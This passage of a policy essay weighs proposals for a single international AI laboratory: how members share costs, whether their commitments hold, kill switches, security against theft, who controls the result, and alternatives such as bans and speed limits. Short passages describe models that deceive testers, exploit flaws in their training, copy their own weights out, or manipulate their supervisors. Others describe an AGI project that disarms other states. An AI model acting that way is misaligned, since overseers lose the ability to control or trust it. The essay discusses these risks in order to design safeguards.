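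Under the blueprint, members would pool money, chips, data and staff at a few main sites and share licences to the resulting models, possibly in proportion to what each had contributed. Appointed managers would run the laboratory day to day so that members wouldn't need consensus on everything. The blueprint leaves most other rules to the founders. Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, which they consider too much for most countries alone but affordable for a group.

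Woodward and Rogoyski are more doubtful. They think nearly all countries can control how they run and use AI, but cannot keep pace with the leaders in training frontier models, because the cost of training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They would pool regional resources too, but combine this with negotiated guarantees of access and the use of models that anyone can download. The blueprint also assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of them sold by American companies, so the laboratory would still depend on the suppliers it is meant to escape. Washington could cut it off much as it cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

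A middle power that joined would gain a guaranteed supply of AI and more bargaining power. It would have joined because it could not afford to develop frontier AI alone, so it would have little reason to leave after learning the methods. The United States might lose customers and researchers to the project, and China might welcome a group that weakened American control over the market.

The laboratory could also intensify the race. Abecassis and colleagues hope it will reach the frontier and perhaps surpass it, which would add a competitor. They also say it could be useful without leading, and could specialise in reliable systems. If it stayed well behind, it would give the leaders no reason to speed up, but its members would still depend on them for the best models, and could end that dependence completely only if the laboratory joined the race.

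The blueprint could help more as a bargaining tool. European governments negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc and considered threatening to build a rival, but realised that they lacked the technology. MacAskill thinks allies would get better terms from Washington if they formed a coalition first, and a working laboratory would let them credibly threaten to proceed without the United States. Canada and Germany, both founders in his plan, already have an AI alliance. Hogg (2026) reports in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* that Canada showcased it in September 2026. If such a group later merged its laboratory into a larger one, the extra competitor would be temporary.

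### Leaving with the methods

Arms control treaties usually let a member withdraw after giving notice. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement that limits training compute. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a member that saw an outsider start building could leave the agreement before the outsider caught up. Four months is shorter than the notice period in about 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites.

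In a joint laboratory, the same four months' notice would have to protect the members from one another. All members would have an equal right to leave, but leaving would be far more useful to some than to others. In MacAskill's plan, half of the laboratory's computing power would be in the United States, which could therefore leave with trained staff and working data centres. New Zealand would leave with a few experts and nowhere for them to use what they knew. A longer notice period would give the other members more time to prepare, but the departing researchers would still keep what they had learned.

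The founders could leave out a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members would then generally have no right to leave, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that right. Finke expects states would be more likely to violate an agreement that left them too little sovereignty. He also assumes that without technical means of enforcement, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But a government that thinks it is about to get superintelligence may not care much about its reputation.

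Technical enforcement might work better. Finke describes proposals in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. This could matter because, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement based only on verification would become unstable and dangerous if important states believed that a member could suddenly break away and gain an advantage. But a member would have to trust that its rivals could not use the keys to shut down its hospitals and banks during an unrelated dispute.

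### Whether the promises would survive success

In all these designs, states give something up now for benefits that mostly come later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it would be impossible or would leave it worse off. A commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through.

Suppose MacAskill's laboratory succeeds and is worth 100. The United States gets 52 if it keeps the agreement. If it takes everything, it gets 100 minus what it loses from its partners' retaliation, so that loss must exceed 48 to deter it. Early on, the allies could probably impose a loss that large by cutting off Dutch chipmaking machines and Japanese materials. Forethought notes that American dependence on these supplies could end once the United States had its own chip industry or owned enough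 chips. If the laboratory's value grew tenfold in the meantime, the loss would have to be ten times as large.

Money is easier to share than military advantage. A government that has just become enormously rich may not care much about the other 48, and a small part of a very large sum can satisfy its partners. But a military advantage that makes one country more secure can make another less secure.

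The timing is also worse for the allies than it was with Intelsat. When the United States promised to renegotiate Intelsat as a concession to the Europeans, all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen its partners. MacAskill's treaty would have members settle the permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI increased the American lead, the allies would negotiate when they had the least bargaining power.

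MacAskill tries to solve this with physical safeguards. All founders would have kill switches for the data centres, and it would take six founders to reassemble the encrypted model weights. These would be real obstacles to a sudden takeover, but half of the computing power running the assembled model would be in the United States. He also thinks Washington might refuse to give foreigners kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. The United States could then break the agreement and keep its own chips.

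The model could be another safeguard. The draft treaty would forbid training it to be loyal to a single country or person, and a model that refused to help break the agreement would make a takeover harder. But the founders would need a way to check this, and a government that controlled the weights could try to train the model to comply.

Non-members would have the weakest guarantees. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could turn into a de facto world government. Countries that expected this might steal the weights, cut corners on safety or attack the data centres, so the project would have to reassure them about their sovereignty. Yet non-members would hold no kill switches or pieces of the model, and the members could vote to revoke any non-member's good standing.

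*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading the benefits without a joint laboratory, by encouraging people around the world to own shares in the companies that develop AGI. Shareholders would have legal rights from the start. A government could still seize their shares, and the proposal includes efforts to reduce that risk.

A promise is most credible when the other side can punish a breach. The United States would therefore find it easier to make a believable promise to China, which has its own chips, developers and nuclear weapons, than to most of its own allies. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly reflects this, since the two countries would be the first members of its governing council and would independently check each other. Weaker members could ask for benefits that nobody can take back, such as models that run on chips in their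 own countries. But a member with its own chips and a copy of the best model would have most of what it needs to start a rival project.

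## Dangers of having only one laboratory

Even if every member kept its promises and no rival project started, the laboratory's own scientists could build a system that nobody knows how to control. It would then matter little that the laboratory, rather than a company, had built it. Scher and colleagues would halt dangerous development everywhere for this reason. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Miotti also helped write the MAGIC proposal, which is compatible with this position because MAGIC would not go beyond what it could prove safe.

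A monopolist that stops work loses only time, whereas a company with rivals also loses customers to them. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore expect that MAGIC would "stop building and wait" if it couldn't prove a system safe. But that would happen only if someone noticed the danger early enough and had both the authority and the will to stop.

### Who could stop the work

Technical staff would probably learn of a danger first. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designs safeguards for a project run by the American government, and most of them would suit an international one. Staff would report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and each time "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. By 2025, AI companies had chosen different factors for their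 own tests: 2 at OpenAI, 4 at Anthropic and 6 at Google DeepMind. If the laboratory increased its effective compute 64-fold, staff would report six times using OpenAI's factor, three times using Anthropic's and twice using Google DeepMind's.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A model could escape control even faster than that, and before its training was complete, so the proposal would also let technical staff start an emergency pause. A scientist who thought the leaders were ignoring a risk could have a representative argue the case without naming the scientist.

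The proposals give the final decision to different people:

| Proposal | Who decides whether to continue | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | no body named | unclear |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | a board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress | the next stage does not begin |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | a political council, advised by a separate agency | the training run does not begin |
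| MacAskill | members, who vote by share | depends on the safety policy they have adopted |

Whether training stops or continues by default may matter more than who makes the decision. Suppose a council needs a two-thirds majority to act. If it has to approve each training run, a little over a third of the votes can keep the laboratory idle. If training continues until the council votes to stop it, the same minority can keep the laboratory running.

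*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for a Canadian think tank, most directly answers the objection that it matters little who builds a dangerous system. It proposes sorting AI systems into four levels of risk. Only the joint laboratory could build systems at the third level. Nobody, including the laboratory, could build systems at the fourth until better methods of control existed. If scientists disagreed about a system's level, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate.

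States would still have to agree on how much risk is tolerable. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear power plants as one possible reference point. The chance of severe damage to a plant's reactor core typically has to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. The slowest development in Gan's model carried a 6% risk of catastrophe over 69 months, or about 1% a year, which is about a hundred times the nuclear limit for a much worse kind of accident. A council that adopted the nuclear standard and believed Gan's numbers would have to forbid even that pace. A council that wanted the laboratory to produce something would probably choose a looser standard, and could later loosen it further.

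### Whether the members would want to stop

Governments would have given up their own projects and paid for this one, so they would want results. Ministers can't show voters a catastrophe that a pause prevented, as they could a new medicine. A monopoly with impatient owners might do little to slow development, since in Gan's model impatience speeds it up just as rivalry does.

MacAskill's plan creates some of this pressure, because its huge training runs are meant to put the project far ahead before it slows down. In Forethought's account of the plan, he writes that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable at the critical point. The laboratory would then have to slow down or pause, after developing AI faster than anyone else, just as its models became most useful.

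Hastings-Woodhouse expects a similar problem in an American project, whose main purpose would probably be to reach AGI before the country's adversaries do. The project should therefore look for evidence of how hard AI is to control from the beginning. If models kept deceiving their testers or exploiting flaws in their training as they grew more capable, that would be a reason to stop trying to build AGI quickly. The people who estimate the risks would work separately from those responsible for reducing them, who might want to report success. These rules are sensible, but a government that relied on the project for its security could dismiss the board.

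Members might also compete inside the laboratory. No such laboratory exists, so there is little direct evidence, but joint weapons programmes are a discouraging comparison. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests the Joint Strike Fighter as a possible model for an allied AI project. The United States gets the aircraft's advanced capabilities first and benefits most, while its allies have limited access. Early access to an AI model could be worth far more than early access to a fighter, particularly if the model could help develop its successor. Each government would then want its own citizens in the teams that saw results first. MAGIC's separate compartments would make those posts more valuable, because a country with nobody in a compartment would know nothing about the work done there.

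*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines three ways joint safety research might backfire: by advancing dangerous capabilities, revealing sensitive information, or giving one side an opportunity to harm the other. The risk varies by subject, so rivals working at separate institutions can limit their cooperation to safer subjects. If one joint laboratory were the only permitted site for high-risk development, they would have to do the most sensitive work together.

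This rivalry would still be easier to manage than a race between countries. A director could order every team to stop at once, and no team could legally continue elsewhere. The laboratory could also make early access less valuable by delivering each model to all members at the same time, as Goldstein and Salib propose for the United States and China.

### One target for thieves

The laboratory would hold the only legal copies of the world's most capable models, and every foreign intelligence service would know where they were. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that protecting model weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. It describes wartime Los Alamos, which appeared on no maps and where scientists' children went to school behind fences. Despite these precautions, Klaus Fuchs passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

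But several badly guarded sites may be worse than one well-guarded site. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former state hackers and special forces operators, describes today's AI companies as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies have equally good models and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 41%. A single laboratory would be safer if its own risk were below 41%.

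That comparison leaves out two differences. Spies who now divide their efforts among five companies would all target the laboratory, and a theft would do more damage because no other developer could legally match the stolen system. The laboratory would therefore need much better protection than any company has now. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop the most capable states without government help.

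*Domestic frontier AI regulation* expects that such protection, with its strict checks on people, buildings and computers, would severely affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research. A company in a race might not survive these effects. A laboratory without rivals could tolerate slower research more easily than the loss of the few people who understand how to make its models safe. MacAskill hopes that good researchers would accept burdensome security more willingly for an international project than for a purely American one, but he also lists the larger number of participants as a disadvantage for security. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, the American security services would guard the laboratory, which might reassure Washington but would do little to reassure China.

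### The comparison with maximum-containment laboratories

Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, use Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories, where biologists handle the deadliest pathogens, such as Ebola, as a precedent for working rules and decision-making. The proposed AI laboratory would have methods for protecting research secrets and keeping out intruders, and contingency plans for recognising and responding to threats that advanced AI might pose to global security.

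Biology is in one respect a better guide here than nuclear energy, because a stolen virus can be multiplied, much as stolen weights can be copied. The laboratory therefore has to prevent the first loss. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that many precautions in biology work against both theft and accidents. Tracking dangerous materials and limiting who can handle them mainly prevents theft, but also keeps untrained people away. An AI laboratory could similarly record every copy of its weights and restrict who may run them. It could also require staff to report near misses, such as a model that almost got around its restrictions.

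The comparison is weaker for a model that can plan. A virus doesn't look for gaps in the rules, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful model might copy its own weights to outside computers or manipulate the people supervising it. A BSL-4 laboratory also succeeds if only knowledge leaves the building, but member states would want to use the AI laboratory's models in their hospitals, companies and perhaps armies, and every use would create a new connection to protect.

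*The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (2024) counts 64 BSL-4 laboratories, so they are not a precedent for a monopoly. Smallpox is a closer parallel, because after vaccination had eliminated the disease, the World Health Organization allowed only two laboratories to keep the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. Yet in 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a government storeroom in Maryland.

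### One research programme, or fewer than ten

If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, nobody knows which line of research will succeed. A single laboratory might put its best people on the wrong approach for years. Its leaders might not recognise the mistake, because every scientist with access to its models would work for them.

MAGIC's alternative, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, would let several lines of research proceed at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of eight laboratories has an independent 10% chance of finding a reliable method of control. The chance that at least one succeeds, which is enough to solve the research problem, is 57%. But if each laboratory also has a copy of the best model and a 2% chance per year of having it stolen, the annual chance of at least one theft is 15%, compared with 2% for a single laboratory.

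If each laboratory trains its own dangerous models, the same arithmetic applies to accidents. This is a reason to have many groups study safety but very few build the most capable systems. MAGIC would partly achieve this, because outside researchers could still work on basic problems such as understanding what happens inside a model. The laboratory might also let them use its computers remotely. However, they would mostly have to study weaker models, and a method that controls those may fail on stronger ones.

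Hausenloy and colleagues also point out that the laboratory could put its hardware in one place without moving all the researchers there. That is hard to reconcile with their rule that sensitive machines have no connection to outside networks. The laboratory could build a private network, but it would then have to guard every office on that network.

Another way to get variety is to divide one laboratory into competing teams. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach to safety its own team, have the teams meet regularly to compare results, and merge them if one direction looked especially promising. This compromises security less than a network does, though all the teams would still depend on the same leaders for money and computing time. The plan also conflicts with MAGIC's compartments. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a precedent for those compartments, the BSL-4 laboratory at the Wuhan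 Institute of Virology, where groups work independently. Compartments limit what one spy can steal, but they make it harder for one group to notice another's mistake. Wuhan is also an awkward example because scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory there.

### Whoever controls the laboratory

If the scientists do learn to control superintelligence, whoever directs them could become extremely powerful. *AGI and World Government*, a research note by MacAskill and Hadshar for Forethought, explains how this might happen. The project would have to decide what its AI should value and whom it should obey, and by default its governing board would make the final decision. If that AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone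 else from developing superintelligence. Other countries would then have only as much power as the project chose to leave them.

MacAskill and Hadshar don't know how fast such an improvement would be, or how long it would last. If it were slow, or if the project still needed outside suppliers, other governments would have time to respond. Competition among several developers with similar models might also prevent any one of them from dominating, and an exclusive laboratory would remove that protection by design.

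A joint laboratory makes it more likely that one institution will dominate the world, but less likely that one person will control that institution. A private company is the least likely to gain such dominance, because its own government has police and soldiers and can take it over. Nobody can do that to a coalition of governments that includes the strongest military and the whole chip supply chain. But if a company did come to dominate the world, its chief executive might become a dictator, while in a coalition the other members could resist a government that turned authoritarian.

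MacAskill and Hadshar would give control to a coalition of democracies. They cite a survey across 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. They would fix each country's voting power so that no country could gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. They also argue that going from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people would increase moral diversity far more than going from that coalition to all of humanity. That is little comfort to the more than nine-tenths of the world's population who live outside MacAskill's nine founding countries.

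MacAskill's physical checks would require at least six of the nine founders to cooperate to decrypt the weights, and would give all nine access to shutdown switches. These checks protect against one member taking over. They would also let smaller founders stop dangerous work that they could not stop by voting. The United States could set the pace of development by simple majority, but any four founders could refuse to decrypt the weights. If each founder could use the shutdown switches alone, a small founder such as New Zealand could halt the project.

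Such a project would also be much easier to disrupt than to steal from. Suppose a hostile intelligence service has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each founder's part of the system. Its chance of getting six pieces of the key is about 1 in 16,000, but its chance of reaching at least one shutdown switch is 61%. That may be an acceptable trade-off, since members can restart a data centre but can't recover stolen weights. It would be less acceptable once hospitals and power grids depended on the laboratory's models. Members might then ask for a switch that needs several founders to agree, which would make an emergency stop slower.

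The encryption would not stop six founders, such as the United States and five allies, from decrypting the model together and using the laboratory against everyone else. The other three founders could still shut down the data centres if three switches were enough, but countries outside the founding group would have no switch and no rival developer to turn to.

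## How to get there, and whether a ban or a speed limit would do instead

Companies own nearly everything the joint laboratory would need, including the best models and most of the advanced chips, and they employ the people who know how to use them. Governments would have to bring all of this into one institution, and the companies would know about the plan in advance.

### The rush before a ban

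Suppose governments announce a year in advance that only the laboratory may train models above some compute threshold. A company that finished a large model just before the ban could keep selling it for years, and its competitors could not legally build a better one. Developers would therefore have more reason to hurry that year than in an ordinary year of the race. Governments would also have reason to hurry, because a country with better models and more chips could demand a larger share of the laboratory.

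Export controls have already had this effect on a smaller scale. Chinese companies stocked up on Nvidia's chips before American rules tightened, and in 2023 Chinese chipmakers bought unusually large numbers of Dutch machines before new restrictions took full effect.

Gan's model of the takeoff period suggests a rough upper limit for the rush. A racing developer that raised the share of its compute used for capability research from 50% to 95% would progress only about 38% faster, making about 16 and a half months of progress during the year of notice. Few companies would go that far, because they would have no compute left to serve customers. Even four and a half extra months of progress would be a small drawback if the ban lasted ten years. But if the US Senate then rejected the treaty, developers would have made the extra progress and there would be no ban.

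Governments could weaken the incentive to rush by making companies hand over or delete any model above the threshold that they trained after talks began. Lifland would avoid the notice period by having the United States halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Chinese companies could keep working during the talks, so the United States would be giving up part of its lead to make its offer believable.

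### Belfield's five phases

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes an allied partnership that would absorb other projects only after it had proved itself, rather than by a single deadline.

| Phase | What happens | How it could speed up the race | How it could slow the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Partners settle the money and the site, and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips | The advance order pays for more chip production | Hardly at all yet |
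| 2. Pilot | The partnership trains one frontier model | Member countries may receive copies of the weights | Companies can adopt its methods of risk assessment |
| 3. Growth | It builds a larger cluster of chips every one to two years | Public money makes larger training runs possible | Members can decide to stop before each new cluster |
| 4. Folding in | Chipmakers sell their best chips mainly, and perhaps only, to the partnership | Companies hoard chips beforehand | Fewer Western developers compete |
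| 5. Agreements with adversaries | The partnership shares information with China and may allow inspections | If talks fail, China faces one much larger project | Each side can see how fast the other is going |

The first three phases would not remove any competitor, because companies could keep training their own models. Belfield intends the partnership to work with companies instead of competing with them, and the American government would mainly help with land, permits, energy and security. If the agreement took a year, and the pilot and the first enlargement took one to two years each, the fourth phase would begin three to five years after the start. At their current pace, companies would release several generations of models in that time.

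The fourth phase would still not ban private development. Chipmakers would reserve their newest chips for the partnership for a set period, and companies could buy them later or build smaller models with the chips they had. This would restrict companies less than a ban, but it would also be easier to get around. A company that could buy no new chips for two years would still get the equivalent of four to nine times as much compute out of its old ones, by the two estimates of progress in training methods given earlier. The partnership would probably need a ban to become the only site for high-risk development.

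In his 2024 plan, Belfield expected costs to push companies toward governments, because a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company" even for the largest firms. Alphabet now plans to spend nearly that much in a single year without a government partner, so the leading companies may be less interested in sharing costs than he hoped.

Belfield would exclude China even in the fifth phase, because he considers the risk of espionage unacceptable. He thinks the gradual build-up would reassure Beijing, since an ally paying for an enormous joint cluster would be unlikely to have a secret one of the same size. That would ease fears of a hidden project, but China would have more reason to fear the visible one, especially as the plan would tighten existing chip controls. The partnership would probably slow the race between Western companies from the fourth phase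 on, but the race with China could get worse for years before anyone negotiated about it.

### Compensation and competition law

Belfield estimates that nationalising the AI companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and expects strong legal and political opposition to taking them without payment. Technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so destroying their prospects would also hurt anyone with a pension invested in shares. He therefore prefers a partnership in which companies can still make a profit.

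A ban on its own might cost much less, because most of the compensation could be for what the laboratory takes from AI companies. In 1887 the American Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value when the state outlawed alcohol. Governments might similarly owe nothing to AI companies that lost the right to train larger models but kept their customers and data centres. But the laboratory would want to use the companies' model weights and training methods, and in 1984 the court held that the government may have to pay when it takes trade secrets.

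How governments calculated the payment would also affect the rush. If they paid the market price on the day of the transfer, each company would want to own the most impressive model it could by that day. They could remove this incentive by using the price from before the announcement. Paying shareholders a part of the laboratory's future income would be cheaper at first, but the shareholders would then want the laboratory to hurry.

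Competition law is a further obstacle. In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of the three leading AI developers seems as clear an example as any. Even a private agreement to slow down could resemble a cartel that restricts output, which the Sherman Act forbids. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over certain voluntary agreements made under government supervision, but it is for defence needs and emergencies, so a permanent monopoly would need its own statute. Regulators in the European Union and other large markets might also have to approve the merger.

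A speed limit set by law mostly avoids this problem, because companies can obey the law without having to agree with one another.

### What the laboratory adds to a ban

If governments could enforce a ban on high-risk development everywhere, the race would end even if no site were exempt. Gan's common speed limit also achieved its full effect while the companies remained separate. The case for the laboratory therefore depends on the work it would do.

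In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that such a ban implies a "sanctioned venue and institution" where somebody builds the technology to find out whether it is safe. Ball thinks this would be the worst way to build it, but his reasoning can also be used to argue for the joint laboratory that MAGIC proposes.

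Governments could start with a ban and open the laboratory later, once there was a method of control worth testing on stronger models. Scientists might learn a great deal in the meantime from theory and from today's models. Until the laboratory opened, spies would have no single site to target, and governments would have no joint project to fight over. The drawback is that specialists would move to other work during the ban, and the laboratory would have to train their replacements.

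The main alternatives differ in what they forbid and in who could keep working:

| Proposal | What becomes illegal | Who may still develop frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive laboratory | High-risk training anywhere else | The laboratory |
| Red lines | Specified dangerous abilities or conduct | Any developer that stays within the lines |
| Ban on superintelligence | Building superintelligence, for everyone | Any developer that stops short of it |
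| Domestic speed limit | Using or improving models faster than the law allows | American companies, and foreign ones without restriction |
| Verified international slowdown | Going faster than the treaty allows | Several companies in several countries |

### Red lines first

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Some campaigners for red lines think a joint laboratory is a distraction because AI safety needs enforcement and political will more than it needs further research. They want governments to agree on the prohibitions first, then set up an inspection body like the IAEA to check compliance.

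They also expect this to be much easier than merging companies whose chief executives can barely cooperate. Companies already accepted part of the idea at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where they promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. China's premier, Li Qiang, has also said AI needs a red line.

The campaigners point out that treaties often leave the technical details for later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. The European Union passed its AI Act before it had settled every threshold, and then created an office to work on them. Their nuclear example fits less well, because the IAEA was founded eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

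Red lines, like the laboratory's ban, would bind every developer and need inspectors. Governments would avoid the merger, the compensation and the arguments over who controls the result. But companies could race up to the line, and the one that stopped closest to it might be the most successful. A line at AI that automates AI research would also be hard to police, given how widely METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied. If making AI safe takes experiments with very capable models, companies would still do those experiments while competing with each other.

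### Miotti's ban without an exempt site

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, now runs ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti's longer case for a treaty, published in June, does not propose an exempt laboratory.

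The United States would ban superintelligence at home and then seek an agreement with other countries. Members would watch the chip supply chain and large data centres, and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence work against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build it. A commentary published by RUSI, a defence institute in London, recommends a similar sequence for Britain: ban development on its own soil, then gather a coalition.

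This treaty shares the laboratory's ban and most of its inspections, without creating an institution that could dominate the world or have its model weights stolen. It would also be easier to explain to voters. Its weak point is defining what is banned, since inspectors would need a measurable limit well below superintelligence, and developers could compete up to that limit. Miotti also expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to make monitoring much harder, perhaps within a few years. That is a good reason to start soon, but it also means a ban with no plan for ending it may become unenforceable.

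### Would a shared laboratory make the ban last?

Supporters of the laboratory can reply that states keep a promise longer when they get something for it. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that renounced nuclear weapons were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology, and richer members of the Montreal Protocol pay into a fund that helps poorer ones replace the banned chemicals. A country that gave up advanced AI might miss out on new medicines and economic growth, and developing it secretly would cost less every year. The laboratory would offer a lawful way to get those benefits, and members could exclude a country they caught cheating.

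In the milder case of the RAND game, a penalty of more than 28 was enough to deter cheating, so losing access to benefits worth 30 would deter it just as a sanction would. The threat would also be more believable than many sanctions, because members could carry it out just by ending a cheating country's access.

But the laboratory has to produce something first. Under MAGIC's rules, it would release nothing it had not proved safe, and a government that had received nothing for ten years would lose little by leaving. If the laboratory went faster to satisfy its members, it would take more of the risks the ban was meant to prevent. States could also share many benefits without a frontier laboratory, by jointly paying for narrow medical AI and for access to existing models. The reply is therefore strongest for a ban that lasts decades, and even then only if the most valuable uses of AI turn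 out to need systems above the limit.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei would leave the companies separate and regulate them. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The law he proposes would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. It would also let the government block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

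Two further rules concern speed. One would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry. The other would require a company that trains a much more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants it to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

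The wait would add less time than Amodei hopes. He wrote in the September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Both estimates come from the same model, so their agreement adds little confidence. The agency could require a longer wait, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait may get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan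 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The law shares the laboratory's main advantage over voluntary restraint, which is that no American company could gain by ignoring it. It also keeps several research teams at work and needs no merger, treaty or huge payment to shareholders. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused carelessly, and states could pass stricter laws. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei on both points, but calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" and doubts that careful operation can make the risks small.

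Under a speed limit, companies would still gain from leading the market, so they would look for ways to go faster within the rules and would lobby over what the rules say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the terms while Anthropic is winning the race. That objection is a stronger reason to have somebody else write the law than to reject a limit that would also bind Anthropic.

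A domestic law would not slow China. Amodei would hold China back with controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres, and with better protection for American models. This might preserve the American lead long enough for a short slowdown. If making AI safe takes many years, as Lifland believes, the limit would have to become international.

Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a plan for a speed limit. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries developed AI slowly under inspection. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. Openness would also make it harder for any signatory to get far ahead. The plan needs nearly as much trust in inspections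 as an exclusive laboratory does, and countries that had not signed could use whatever the companies published. But China would not have to put its researchers in a foreign laboratory, and each country would still have its own AI industry if the agreement failed.

### What governments and companies supported in late 2026

By September 2026, world leaders were talking about the pace of AI. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical steps. Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had proposed a joint facility in 2024. After heads of state made a separate statement in September 2026, Brakel, the institute's policy director, asked for something more immediate in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026).

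Britain has chosen international principles over a ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators have introduced bills against superintelligence in Britain and the United States. More than 70 members of the British parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the British bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On November 30, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

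A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, is more modest. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

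American opposition to regulation makes any binding treaty difficult for now. President Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate.

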